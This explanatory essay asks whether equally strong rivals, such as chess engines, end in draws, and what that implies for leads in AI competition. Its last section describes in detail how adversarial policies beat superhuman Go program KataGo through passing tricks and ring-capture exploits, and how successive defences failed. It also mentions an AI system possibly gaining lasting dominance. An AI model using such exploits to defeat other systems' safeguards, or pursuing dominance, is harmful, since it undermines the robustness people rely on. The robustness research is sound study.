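# Do Equal Rivals End in Stalemate? Chess-Engine Draws and Open-Ended Competition

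## What is the argument from chess draws?

A chess engine is a computer program that plays chess. The strongest engines have been far better than any human for about two decades, but when they play one another from the normal starting position, almost every game ends in a draw. Some people expect something similar to happen with artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that if AI systems become much more capable than humans, rival systems will all approach the same upper limit of ability, and their contests in business, science or war will also end without a winner.

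Some people in online debates about superintelligence argue that two superintelligent players would draw every game of chess, even if one were much more intelligent, because the rules limit how well anyone can play. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some who make this argument still consider chess a bad guide to what rival AI systems would do. Reality, taken as a game, probably has a limit too, but they think it is so high that no AI would come near it before converting the Earth into computing hardware.

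Other writers use chess to predict what superintelligent AI would be like. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from chess programs that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". This is a weaker conclusion than the one about draws, because a system can fall well short of omnipotence and still beat every rival.

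### Elo ratings and the 4000 estimate

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score, where a win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the formula for the higher-rated player is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

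For a difference of 100 rating points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the stronger player should score 64% of the points. Over a hundred games, that could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, because the formula predicts points, not wins. The weaker player's expected share shrinks quickly as the difference grows. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a post about the leading free engine, puts Stockfish at 3700 and Magnus Carlsen's human record at 2882. At that difference of 818, Carlsen at his peak could expect slightly less than one point in a hundred games, most likely from two draws.

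The formula depends only on the difference d between the two ratings. A player rated 1500 should score 64% against one rated 1400, and so should a player rated 1,000,100 against one rated 1,000,000. If two players always draw, each scores half the points. The formula gives one half only when d is zero, so their ratings must be equal, even if one understands much that the other does not. Frequent draws have nearly the same effect. If 98 games in a hundred are drawn and the better player wins the other two, that player scores 51%, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 7 points. So if players above a certain strength always draw with each other, nobody can reach a rating of a million by beating a long series of ever-stronger opponents.

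Frederic Friedel, who co-founded the chess software company ChessBase, puts that height at a rating of about 4000. In *How much faster are computers today?*, Friedel (2026) guessed that a modern supercomputer, given only the rules, could reach 4000 within minutes. When a reader wondered in the comments why nobody had put a top engine on such a machine, Friedel replied that nothing would ever exceed 4000, and that "the reason lies in the game". In August, in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) argued that chess is essentially a draw, and that a computer that calculates deeply enough can always steer the game to at least a draw. On this account, once players reach about 4000, none can beat an opponent of similar strength.

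The reasoning is stronger than the figure of 4000, which Friedel gives as a personal estimate without a calculation. One reader of the August article had calculated a limit of about 3800 around 2010, based on how draws between engines became more common as thinking time and ratings rose. The reader now suspects the limit is closer to 3700, a rating Stockfish has already reached. Rating lists use different pools of players, so this comparison is loose. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, which recorded a top engine rating of 3558 in July 2020, reported no known upper bound on chess performance. Friedel also assumes that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Most strong players believe this, but it has not been proved.

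A further difficulty with any single figure is that a perfect player's rating depends on its style and its opponents. A perfect player never turns a won position into a drawn one, or a drawn position into a lost one, but in a drawn position many moves usually meet that standard. One perfect player might pick among them at random, drift into slightly awkward positions and let weaker opponents draw. Another might always pick the move that is hardest for the opponent to answer, win many more games against imperfect players, and earn a much higher rating. The two would still draw every game against each other. This doesn't weaken the argument from draws, which requires only some level of play at which the strongest players stop beating each other.

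### What the argument assumes

The ceiling of a task is the best performance possible, whoever attempts it. A task is saturated when more ability brings almost no improvement in results. For example, the ceiling of a twenty-word school spelling test is twenty correct answers. A pupil who can spell five thousand words and a pupil who can spell fifty thousand both get full marks, so the test is saturated for both of them and their scores do not reflect the large difference in what they know.

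Saturation is easy to confuse with diminishing returns. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses computer chess as evidence that progress in AI may be slower than progress in hardware. According to the post, the ratings of the best programs have risen along a roughly straight line since the 1980s, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Returns to computing power clearly diminish here, because each further gain of 100 points takes far more computation than the last. But a straight line doesn't indicate a ceiling. If every doubling of computing power adds about the same number of rating points, a program with twice its rival's computing power keeps the same expected score however far both advance. With diminishing returns, a lead takes ever more computation to gain, but the lead disappears from the results only if the line flattens.

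The argument from draws depends on three claims, which its defenders seldom separate. The ceiling claim is that the activity has a best possible performance. The approach claim is that rivals will get close to any such ceiling. The tie claim is that rivals at the ceiling will tie. Some hypothetical cases show that each claim can be false while the other two are true.

Suppose two firms compete to build the longest bridge. Each type of steel has a longest possible span, and both firms reach it within a year, so their bridges end up equally long. Suppose also that metallurgists can always find a stronger steel. The approach claim and the tie claim hold for each steel, but the contest as a whole has no upper limit, and whichever firm gets the next steel first moves ahead again. How much it gains depends on how long the other firm takes to get the same steel.

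The approach claim can be tested on an imaginary kind of chess, played on a board a thousand squares wide with thousands of pieces on each side. In this example, a mathematician has proved that the game is a draw with perfect play, so the ceiling exists. Yet no computer that anyone could build plays it even remotely well. Despite the proof, a program that looks twelve moves ahead beats one that looks ten moves ahead, game after game.

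The claim that perfect players tie fails in a game where two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. The starter removes one match, then answers each of the opponent's moves so that the two turns together remove four. This leaves the opponent facing 20, 16, 12, 8 and finally 4 matches, so the starter always takes the last one, even against a perfect opponent. The players would finish level over a series in which they took turns to start, but many contests outside games happen only once. Unequal resources can also prevent a tie between perfect players, as they would in chess if one player had to begin without a queen.

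The approach claim is the one people most easily take for granted, because they judge engines by how far they surpass humans, which doesn't show how far they remain from perfect play. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* recounts that in 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaZero for less than a day, and it crushed Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion. Stockfish was already far better than any human but still had much room to improve. Even the 3700-rated Stockfish misjudges some positions that a beginner can understand. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows one in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through. A human sees at once that it is a draw, but the engine rates White as clearly winning until it searches far enough ahead to reach the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without progress. The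 post also notes that an engine with such blind spots still beats every human, so a system can dominate its opponents without being anywhere near perfect, which matters for anyone hoping for stalemate.

### Games with fixed rules and contests without them

Chess is a bounded game, meaning that its rules, legal moves and possible results are fixed. In an open-ended competition, participants can add new actions, tools, goals or rules along the way. Companies, armies and research groups are in open-ended competitions, and so are the bridge builders, since a new steel is a new tool.

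The programmer geohot (2023), in *there is no hard takeoff*, explains the difference using the board game Go. A Go program plays against another computer, but that computer is outside the game. The board is much too small to contain a Go-playing machine, and the rules don't involve one, so the game stays equally complex however good the players become. A program that plans in the real world has to account for all the other computers in it, including those its rivals use to plan against it, so its problem gets harder as the players improve.

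That makes it doubtful that an open-ended competition has a ceiling like the one in chess, or at least one that rivals will soon reach. Physics presumably imposes some limit, but a distant one. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that the computation a machine can get from a given amount of energy could still grow about three-million-fold before it reaches the limit for ordinary computing. But the absence of a nearby ceiling would not show that leads last. In the post, geohot rejects a "hard takeoff", a sudden rise in which one AI system leaves everyone else behind, because that system would need more computing power than all of its competitors together, and those competitors are already at work. This objection doesn't depend on a ceiling. Rivals might stay level because they watch, copy and counter one another, even while they are all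 far from the limits of the activity. The argument from draws could therefore be right that rivals would end up level, even if it is wrong about the reason.

Chess is also zero-sum, which means that one side's gain equals the other side's loss. A level result in a zero-sum game is a stalemate in the everyday sense, because neither side gains anything from the other. Much of what AI systems might compete over is not zero-sum, so equal rivals could both gain or both lose, unlike players who draw at chess. Two companies with equally good systems for finding medicines could both grow rich, and their customers would gain as well. Two states with equally good weapons could fight a war that ruins both.

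### Why the answer matters for AI

A lead is one competitor's advantage over the next, and people measure it in results, in ability or in months of progress. A lead can be large by one of these measures and small by another. The pupil with fifty thousand words has a large lead in ability and none in results. An AI developer that is six months ahead of its nearest rival has a large lead in ability if systems are improving quickly, and hardly any if improvement has stalled. Draws between chess engines are evidence only about leads in results. The engines could still differ greatly in other ways, such as how much computation each needs to hold the draw.

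The question matters most for near-peers, rivals close enough in ability and resources that neither is sure to win. If leads between near-peers vanish as AI improves, being first by a few months is less important because the others catch up. A developer that believed this would have less reason to hurry, or to skimp on safety testing for fear of losing the race. If leads last, a few months' head start could be very valuable. If leads grow, for instance because a better AI system is also better at building its successor, one developer, government or AI system could gain lasting dominance over the rest.

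A temporary lead may be enough to decide a competition, even if rivals would eventually have drawn level, if the leader can act on it before then. A chess engine that wins a game cannot use the win to take away its opponent's hardware, and the next game starts from the same position, with the same pieces on both sides. But a company with a temporary advantage can spend the profits on buying the suppliers its rivals depend on, and a state can use a temporary military advantage to stop another state from catching up.

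## Why do the strongest chess engines draw, and do other games end the same way?

Some of the most accurate chess ever played comes from correspondence tournaments, where players may spend days or weeks on a move and use any engine they like. In the final of the 33rd World Correspondence Chess Championship, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, 17 players each played all the others once, for a total of 136 games. According to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 126 games were drawn, and the other ten had a winner only because one player, the former world champion A. S. Dronov, died during the event. Ten players shared the title, each with 15 draws and a win against Dronov. The remaining six drew every game, so the title seems to have depended on whose games with Dronov were still unfinished when he died.

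The organisers could not find 17 qualified players for the next final, so they started it in December 2024 with 15. By August 2026, 54% of the games had finished, all in draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

Jon Edwards won the 32nd final, which ended in 2022, outright, with two wins and 14 draws. But The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributed one of those wins to an opponent's clerical error in entering a move, and the other to an opponent who seems to have forfeited nearly every game. According to the column, only one of the other 120 games ended in an ordinary win. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalled winning an event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, when engines were too weak to matter much. Strong correspondence events now regularly finish without a single win.

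### Draw rates, strength and thinking time

Draws have become more common as players have improved. In the 1886 match that made Wilhelm Steinitz the first world champion, 25% of the games were drawn. In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, more than 75% of the slow games were drawn, which The Spectator attributes to modern players making far fewer mistakes. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) puts the draw rate at about 65 to 75% among elite humans and 95% among top engines. Engines drew less a decade ago. In *CCRL draw percentage?*, clumma counted games from a public rating list and found that the leading engines of 2014 to 2016 drew between 48% and 60% of theirs, though some of their opponents may have been much weaker.

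Like greater strength, longer thinking time leads to more draws. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports the results of games that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, played against itself. It played about 10,000 games at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move, with some randomness added to the first ten moves on each side so that the games would differ. Draws rose from 88% of games at one second a move to 98% at one minute. White's advantage from moving first also shrank. White scores about 54 to 56% in high-level human games, according to Qi, but AlphaZero scored 51.8% with White at one second a move and 50.8% at one minute.

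Engines playing quickly are still some way from this state. In Rebel's *time odds matches*, Stockfish 14 played from balanced openings against a copy of itself that had about a second per move. With twice as much time, it scored 55.4%. With sixteen times as much, it scored 66.8%, so at least a third of those games had a winner.

### The draw margin

A chess player wins by checkmate, so a player with an advantage may still only draw. A king and bishop cannot checkmate a lone king, even though a bishop is worth about three pawns. A king and pawn often cannot beat a lone king that stands in front of the pawn. A player in a worse position may also be able to draw by giving check endlessly, or by repeating moves until the same position has occurred three times.

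As a result, chess has a wide draw margin, the range of disadvantages from which a player can still draw. Engine evaluations, which are given in pawns, provide a rough measure of its width. Stockfish scales them so that an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning. At 0.0, nearly every game ends in a draw. NextChessMove's September 2026 test log, *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), gives a draw rate of 98% for level positions with about a quarter of the material off the board, from a sample of two million games.

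Qi reports that modern engines rate White's starting advantage at about 0.22 to 0.25 pawns, which is about a quarter of what White would need for an even chance of winning. If Black then makes five slight inaccuracies that each add 0.05 to White's advantage, it grows to about half a pawn, and Black is still more likely to draw than to lose. Black can miss the best move and still draw, as long as its mistakes don't add up to more than the margin. An engine can do this long before it plays perfectly, so a high draw rate is poor evidence that engines are close to perfection.

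One of Edwards's games in the 32nd final shows how an advantage can fail to become a win. Edwards had more freedom to manoeuvre and planned to lure one of Black's pawns forward until Black's king lost its protection. Luring the pawn one square further took 37 moves. Edwards believed the next step could be forced too, but it would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after fifty such moves. Edwards tried something else, and the game ended in a draw.

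If particular rules produce the margin, changing them should produce more wins. The AlphaZero researchers tested nine changes, training a new version of the program for each. Their results for normal chess and four of the changes were as follows.

| Rules | Draws at 1 second a move | Draws at 1 minute a move |
|---|---|---|
| Normal chess | 88.2% | 97.9% |
| No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 86.1% | 97.1% |
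| Pawns may also move backwards | 91.6% | 99.0% |
| "Torpedo": pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 71.9% | 89.4% |

A stalemate occurs when a player has no legal move but is not in check. Counting it as a win removed fewer than one draw in a hundred at one minute a move, even though stalemate is a famous way to save a lost game. Torpedo chess produced many more wins, because pawns reach the far side and become queens much sooner. Draws still became more common with more thinking time, as they did under all nine rule changes, and Torpedo chess at one minute a move had about the same draw rate as normal chess at one second. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, suggests that all of these games may be draws with perfect play and that some are harder to play than others.

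Qi instead proposes changing the repetition rule so that White loses if White is responsible for a threefold repetition. In test games between copies of Stockfish, this reduced draws, and in some tests both colours won more often. But punishing repetition by either side increased White's advantage, because Black, who moves second, relies more on repetition for defence.

### Why the TCEC imposes openings

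Frequent draws make it hard to tell which engine is better. If 98% of games are drawn, even an engine that wins all the rest is rated only about 7 Elo points higher. More generally, if a share D of the games are drawn, the better engine can score at most s = 1 − D/2 per game, which corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)). The difference cannot exceed 35 points at a draw rate of 90%, or 191 points at 50%.

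The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is the best-known contest between engines, and its organisers do not let the finalists choose their opening moves. They explain that strong, closely matched engines with plenty of time would draw nearly 90% of games from balanced openings. A final of 100 games might then have 95 draws and end with three wins against two. The winner could owe the title to luck, since five coin tosses would also split three to two in five cases out of eight. The games would also be repetitive. In a 100-game test between leading engines, 88% fell into five opening categories.

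The organisers therefore start each game from a position that favours one side. Each engine plays every opening twice, once with each colour, so neither benefits overall from the bias. For the 2025 final, evaluations after the imposed moves were typically around 1.00, which Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) described as "on the edge of a win and a draw". The better engine shows its strength by winning from the favoured side and drawing from the other.

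The effect is large. In the final that ended in February 2019, Stockfish won 10 games, lost 9 and drew 81. In the 2026 final it won 41, lost 23 and drew 36, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The opponents were different, so the two scores don't measure how Stockfish's lead has changed. But the share of draws fell by more than half over those seven years while the engines grew stronger, so strength alone doesn't determine the draw rate. Stockfish's 59 points out of 100 in 2026 correspond to a rating difference of about 63 points. If 95% of the games had been drawn, winning all the rest would have shown a difference of only 17. A harder starting position can therefore reveal differences in ability between engines that look almost equal from the normal one.

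Correspondence players have begun to experiment in the same way. In the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), one player welcomed a new tournament with TCEC-style openings. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes a separate trial that keeps the normal starting position but changes the scoring, because about 98% of games in many events are now draws. A win is worth five points, and the players split four points for a draw. The player with more material at the end of a drawn game can get three of the four, which rewards an advantage too small for checkmate.

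### What perfect play leads to

Chess can end in a draw under perfect play only because its rules allow draws and its starting position is nearly even. Other games end differently. The result under perfect play is called the game value, and two theorems show that a wide range of games have one.

Zermelo's theorem, which grew out of mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess, applies to two-player games that involve no chance, let both players see everything, have them take turns and must end after a limited number of moves. In every such game, either the first player can force a win, the second player can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Chess meets these conditions when the repetition and fifty-move rules force every game to end. One of the three possibilities must therefore be true of chess, but nobody has proved which.

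The proof works backwards from the end of the game, and a program can do the same if the game is small enough. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, did this for Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. The program marks the finished positions, then goes back one move at a time. A position is a win if the player to move can leave the opponent in a lost position, a draw if the player can't do that but can reach a drawn position, and a loss otherwise. Every position, including the empty board, gets exactly one of these labels.

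The Connect Four calculation took 47 hours on a single processor core and produced an 89.6-gigabyte table. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre column, however well the second plays, and can complete a line by the 41st disc, with one space left on the board. If the first player starts one column to either side, the second can force a draw. If the first player starts in any of the four outer columns, the second can force a win.

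*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the game's result under perfect play. A weak solution also gives each side a practical way to achieve that result from the starting position, and a strong solution gives the result from every position that can arise. Böck's table strongly solves Connect Four. Larger games need other methods. Checkers and Othello have been weakly solved, and both are draws.

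*Checker is solved* (2007) proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and dozens of computers worked on the proof almost continuously from 1989. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work, had surpassed the best human players with a checkers program long before the proof was finished. Othello has roughly 10²⁸ positions, and Takizawa found that perfect play leads to a draw there too, as expert players had predicted.

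Players can still lose a game that would be a draw with perfect play. One example is Nine Men's Morris, an old board game in which players form rows of three. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that sorts drawn positions by how hard it is for the opponent to keep the draw. When the program steered towards an ending in which the opponent would have three pieces against six, the opponent almost always made a mistake on the way and lost.

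Hex cannot end in a draw. Red and Blue take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Red tries to connect one pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain of stones, and Blue tries to connect the other pair. One of them must have succeeded by the time the board is full. If Red's stones are water and Blue's are land, either the water flows between Red's two sides, or an unbroken wall of land stops it by connecting Blue's two sides.

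With perfect play, the first player always wins at Hex. The mathematician John Nash found a short proof in the 1940s, which uses an argument known as strategy stealing:

1. Hex is finite and has no draws, so by Zermelo's theorem one of the players can force a win.
2. Suppose it is the second player. The first player then places a stone anywhere, ignores it, and follows the second player's winning strategy from there.
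3. If the strategy ever calls for a stone on a cell the first player already holds, the first player places a stone on any empty cell instead. An extra stone of one's own can never do harm in Hex.
4. The first player would therefore win as well. Both players cannot win, so the supposition in step 2 is false, and it is the first player who can force a win.

The proof does not show how to win, so large boards have only an ultra-weak solution, and strong players still lose games when they move first. The argument does not apply to chess, because an extra move can do harm. In some chess positions, every legal move makes the player's position worse, and the player would rather pass.

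Zermelo's theorem doesn't cover games in which players hide their cards or move at the same moment. For these there is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It applies to zero-sum games between two players who each have a finite number of strategies, and it lets them choose among those strategies at random. Let A be the table of what the first player wins for each pair of strategies, x the probabilities with which the first player chooses, and y the second player's probabilities. Then there is a value v such that

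max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = v

The left-hand side is the highest average the first player can guarantee, whatever the second does. The middle is the lowest average the second player can hold the first to. Because these averages are equal, the first player wins v on average when both play perfectly.

The value need not be zero, even in a game that looks fair. Suppose two players, Odd and Even, each show one or two fingers at the same time. If the total is three, Even pays Odd three dollars. If it is two or four, Odd pays Even that many dollars. Odd's best strategy is to show one finger with probability 7/12 and two fingers with probability 5/12. If Even shows one finger, Odd's average gain is 3 × 5/12 − 2 × 7/12, or 1/12 of a dollar. If Even shows two, it is 3 × 7/12 − 4 × 5/12, also 1/12. Odd therefore gains about eight cents a round on average,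 whatever Even does. Odd still loses many rounds, and no round ends in a draw.

Two-player poker is similar. When two perfect players meet, one of them wins almost every hand, sometimes a lot of money. Their winnings are equal only on average, because they take turns as dealer. The dealer has an advantage because they act last in most rounds of betting, after seeing what the opponent does.

The claim that perfect players will tie therefore holds for checkers and Othello, and probably for chess. In Connect Four, Hex and the game with 21 matches, the first player wins with perfect play. Hex players often make the game fairer with a rule that lets the second player swap sides after seeing the first move.

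### Starting with fewer pieces

The starting position can also be unequal by design. In an odds game, the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. An amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100 played such games against Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549, to find out how much material would make up for the difference in skill. In a normal game, the Elo formula gives the amateur about one chance in a million.

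When Stockfish played without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about twenty in a row before the amateur managed a draw, and the amateur needed some thirty more games to get the first win. With only a knight missing, Stockfish won every time. The amateur tried to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, the amateur began the queen games with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, the count was 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

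The amateur did far worse with an extra rook than with two extra bishops, although a rook is worth only one point less. The extra rook starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. Until then, the amateur was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and Stockfish had usually won back the missing material before the rook came into play. Extra material helps only if a player can use it in time, and using it takes some skill. As a child, the same player often lost to a parent who played in local tournaments, even with an extra queen.

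These were informal games, and they probably understate what skill can do. Stockfish chooses its moves assuming the opponent will reply well, so it doesn't look for the traps that a weak player is most likely to miss. An engine built to exploit human errors, as the Nine Men's Morris program exploited its opponent's, should succeed with fewer pieces. The amateur also relied entirely on material and found no hidden flaw in Stockfish's play, unlike the amateurs who have beaten superhuman Go programs from a level start. Outside games, no agreed scale exists for comparing a lead in skill with a lead in resources, so the results can't be converted into numbers of soldiers or computers.

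A player with a large enough advantage in resources can defeat a far more skilled opponent, but between players of similar skill, a much smaller advantage is enough. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth only about 50 rating points to an average eight-year-old, about 600 to a good club player and about 1,000 near master level, because weaker players so often give a piece back by mistake. Between top engines, an advantage of about one pawn wins half the games. Stockfish could give an amateur a knight and still win, but if it gave one to an equally strong copy of itself, it would almost certainly lose.

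## Can a player far above human level still lose to a weaker one?

The Elo formula puts all players on a single scale. If A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C, then A is rated 200 points above C and should score 76% against C. Some contests don't fit on such a scale. Suppose one rock-paper-scissors player always shows rock, another always shows paper and a third always shows scissors. Each always beats one of the others and loses to the other. After an equal number of games, all three have the same rating, so the formula gives each player an even chance in every match, even though the winner is certain. Game theorists call a contest like this non-transitive, because A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A.

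A player's exploitability is how much that player loses to an opponent trained specifically to beat them. For a zero-sum game, the exact definition is

exploitability of P = (best average result any opponent can get against P) − v

where v is the game value, the average that the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Count a win at rock-paper-scissors as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, so that v is 0. A player who always shows rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can show paper every time. If a player shows rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 1/4. A player who picks all three at random, equally often, has an exploitability of 0.

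In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock finishes level on average with one who chooses at random, even though the first is as exploitable as a player can be and the second can't be exploited at all. If the same is true of advanced programs, two rivals that finish level with each other may get very different results against a third that has studied them.

### The spinning top hypothesis

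Non-transitivity might matter less as players improve. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors are common among middling players and rare among the best. The paper pictures a game as a spinning top, whose height stands for skill and whose width at each height stands for the amount of cycling among players of that skill. It argues that people enjoy games that reward practice and allow many styles of play. A middling player's style may work well against some opponents and badly against others of the same strength, but at the highest level the result depends mostly on skill. The shape is also narrow at the lowest level, because few ways of playing lose to everybody.

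If they are right, an opponent trained to exploit one particular player should gain little once that player is near the tip. That would support the argument from draws, since such opponents would pose little threat to evenly matched rivals near the tip.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved one part of this picture, that very long cycles exist. The proof constructs a set of players as follows:

1. Give each player a number, and give all of them the same table, which lists the winner of every pairing.
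2. Each player uses its early moves to signal its number to the opponent, while either side can still win.
3. Both look up their pairing in the table, and the listed loser then loses on purpose.

A table of results between players can contain any pattern, including one long cycle in which each player beats the next and the last beats the first. If two players can exchange n bits while each can still win or lose, the cycle can include 2ⁿ players. In Go, each player can fill the 180 points on one half of the board in any order, and the choice of order conveys about 1,000 bits. Either player can still resign afterwards, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ players. Even tic-tac-toe can contain a cycle of 47 players.

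The existence of these contrived, weak players doesn't show that cycles become rare near perfect play. For that part of the hypothesis, Czarnecki and colleagues relied on measurements in nine games. Eight were small board games: Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses, 3×3 Hex, and two sizes each of Go and Quoridor. They created about 1,000 players for each of these games by varying how far ahead the players looked and adding some randomness. Some of the players tried to lose. The ninth was the strategy video game StarCraft II, for which they used about 900 players from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar program.

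They then sorted the players of each game into layers. The top layer consisted of the players in a mixture that nobody in the sample could beat on average. They removed those players and repeated the calculation with the rest until none were left. A strict ranking would put one player in each layer, while rock-paper-scissors would put all three moves in the same layer. In all nine games, the layers were largest at medium strength and smaller towards both ends.

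In some games designed for theorists, cycles don't disappear as players improve. In Blotto, for example, two players secretly divide a fixed number of units among several fields, and each tries to have more units than the other on as many fields as possible. The layers kept growing with skill because a strong player has to be unpredictable about where the units go.

The evidence for Go is thin, because the boards were only 3×3 and 4×4, while the normal board is 19×19. The choice of players also affects the result. In *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) compared seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first superhuman Go program, and found a strict ranking with no cycles. When they sampled a wide variety of players on a 3×3 board, they found strong cycles. They caution that studying programs trained to win shows how those programs compare,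 not what the whole game is like. Strong programs could form a strict ranking even if some way of playing would beat the best of them, as long as none of them plays that way.

### The attack on KataGo

Such a way of playing exists in full-sized Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and before each move it searches possible continuations, a process measured in "visits". With 4,096 visits per move, it was already much stronger than the best humans.

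The researchers trained a second program, the attacker, against a frozen copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its losses. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

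The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

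The researchers trained another attacker against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a deeper flaw. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

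This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker used only 600 visits, and using more did not improve its results.

The attacker was nevertheless a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it because they could capture the small group inside the ring before the ring was in danger. The results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, since the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues also found that attackers trained against the strongest KataGo did not do well against a much earlier and weaker version, so part of what they had learned was specific to their opponent.

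Humans can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, enough that a human professional would normally be practically certain to beat any opponent. The amateur who played Stockfish at odds needed an extra queen to win reliably, whereas the Go expert won despite a large disadvantage by knowing one specific weakness.

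### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring was forming. With this training, the May 2023 version of KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against that version, even when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

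Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. Fine-tuning the original attacker against a KataGo defended this way raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92% and took only 8% of the computation used for the defence. The fine-tuned attack was a slight variant of the old one. Another attacker, without using rings, set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is still superhuman.

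Their next defence was a simulated arms race. They trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat every earlier attacker, but the final attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits per move, the most they tried against it. The defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original version won 66% of its games against the defended one, a difference of about 115 rating points.

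The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's convolutional network assesses the board by combining information from small patches, and KataGo's developer suspected that the network had learned a local test for whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals, but a fine-tuned attacker beat it in 78% of games.

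The table shows the attackers' win rates against versions of KataGo and the transformer program. The last column compares the attacker's training compute with its opponent's.

| Opponent | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | – | 13% |
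| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence with new attacks added | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer program had received so little training that its attacker had used more computation overall, mostly while learning to beat the original KataGo.

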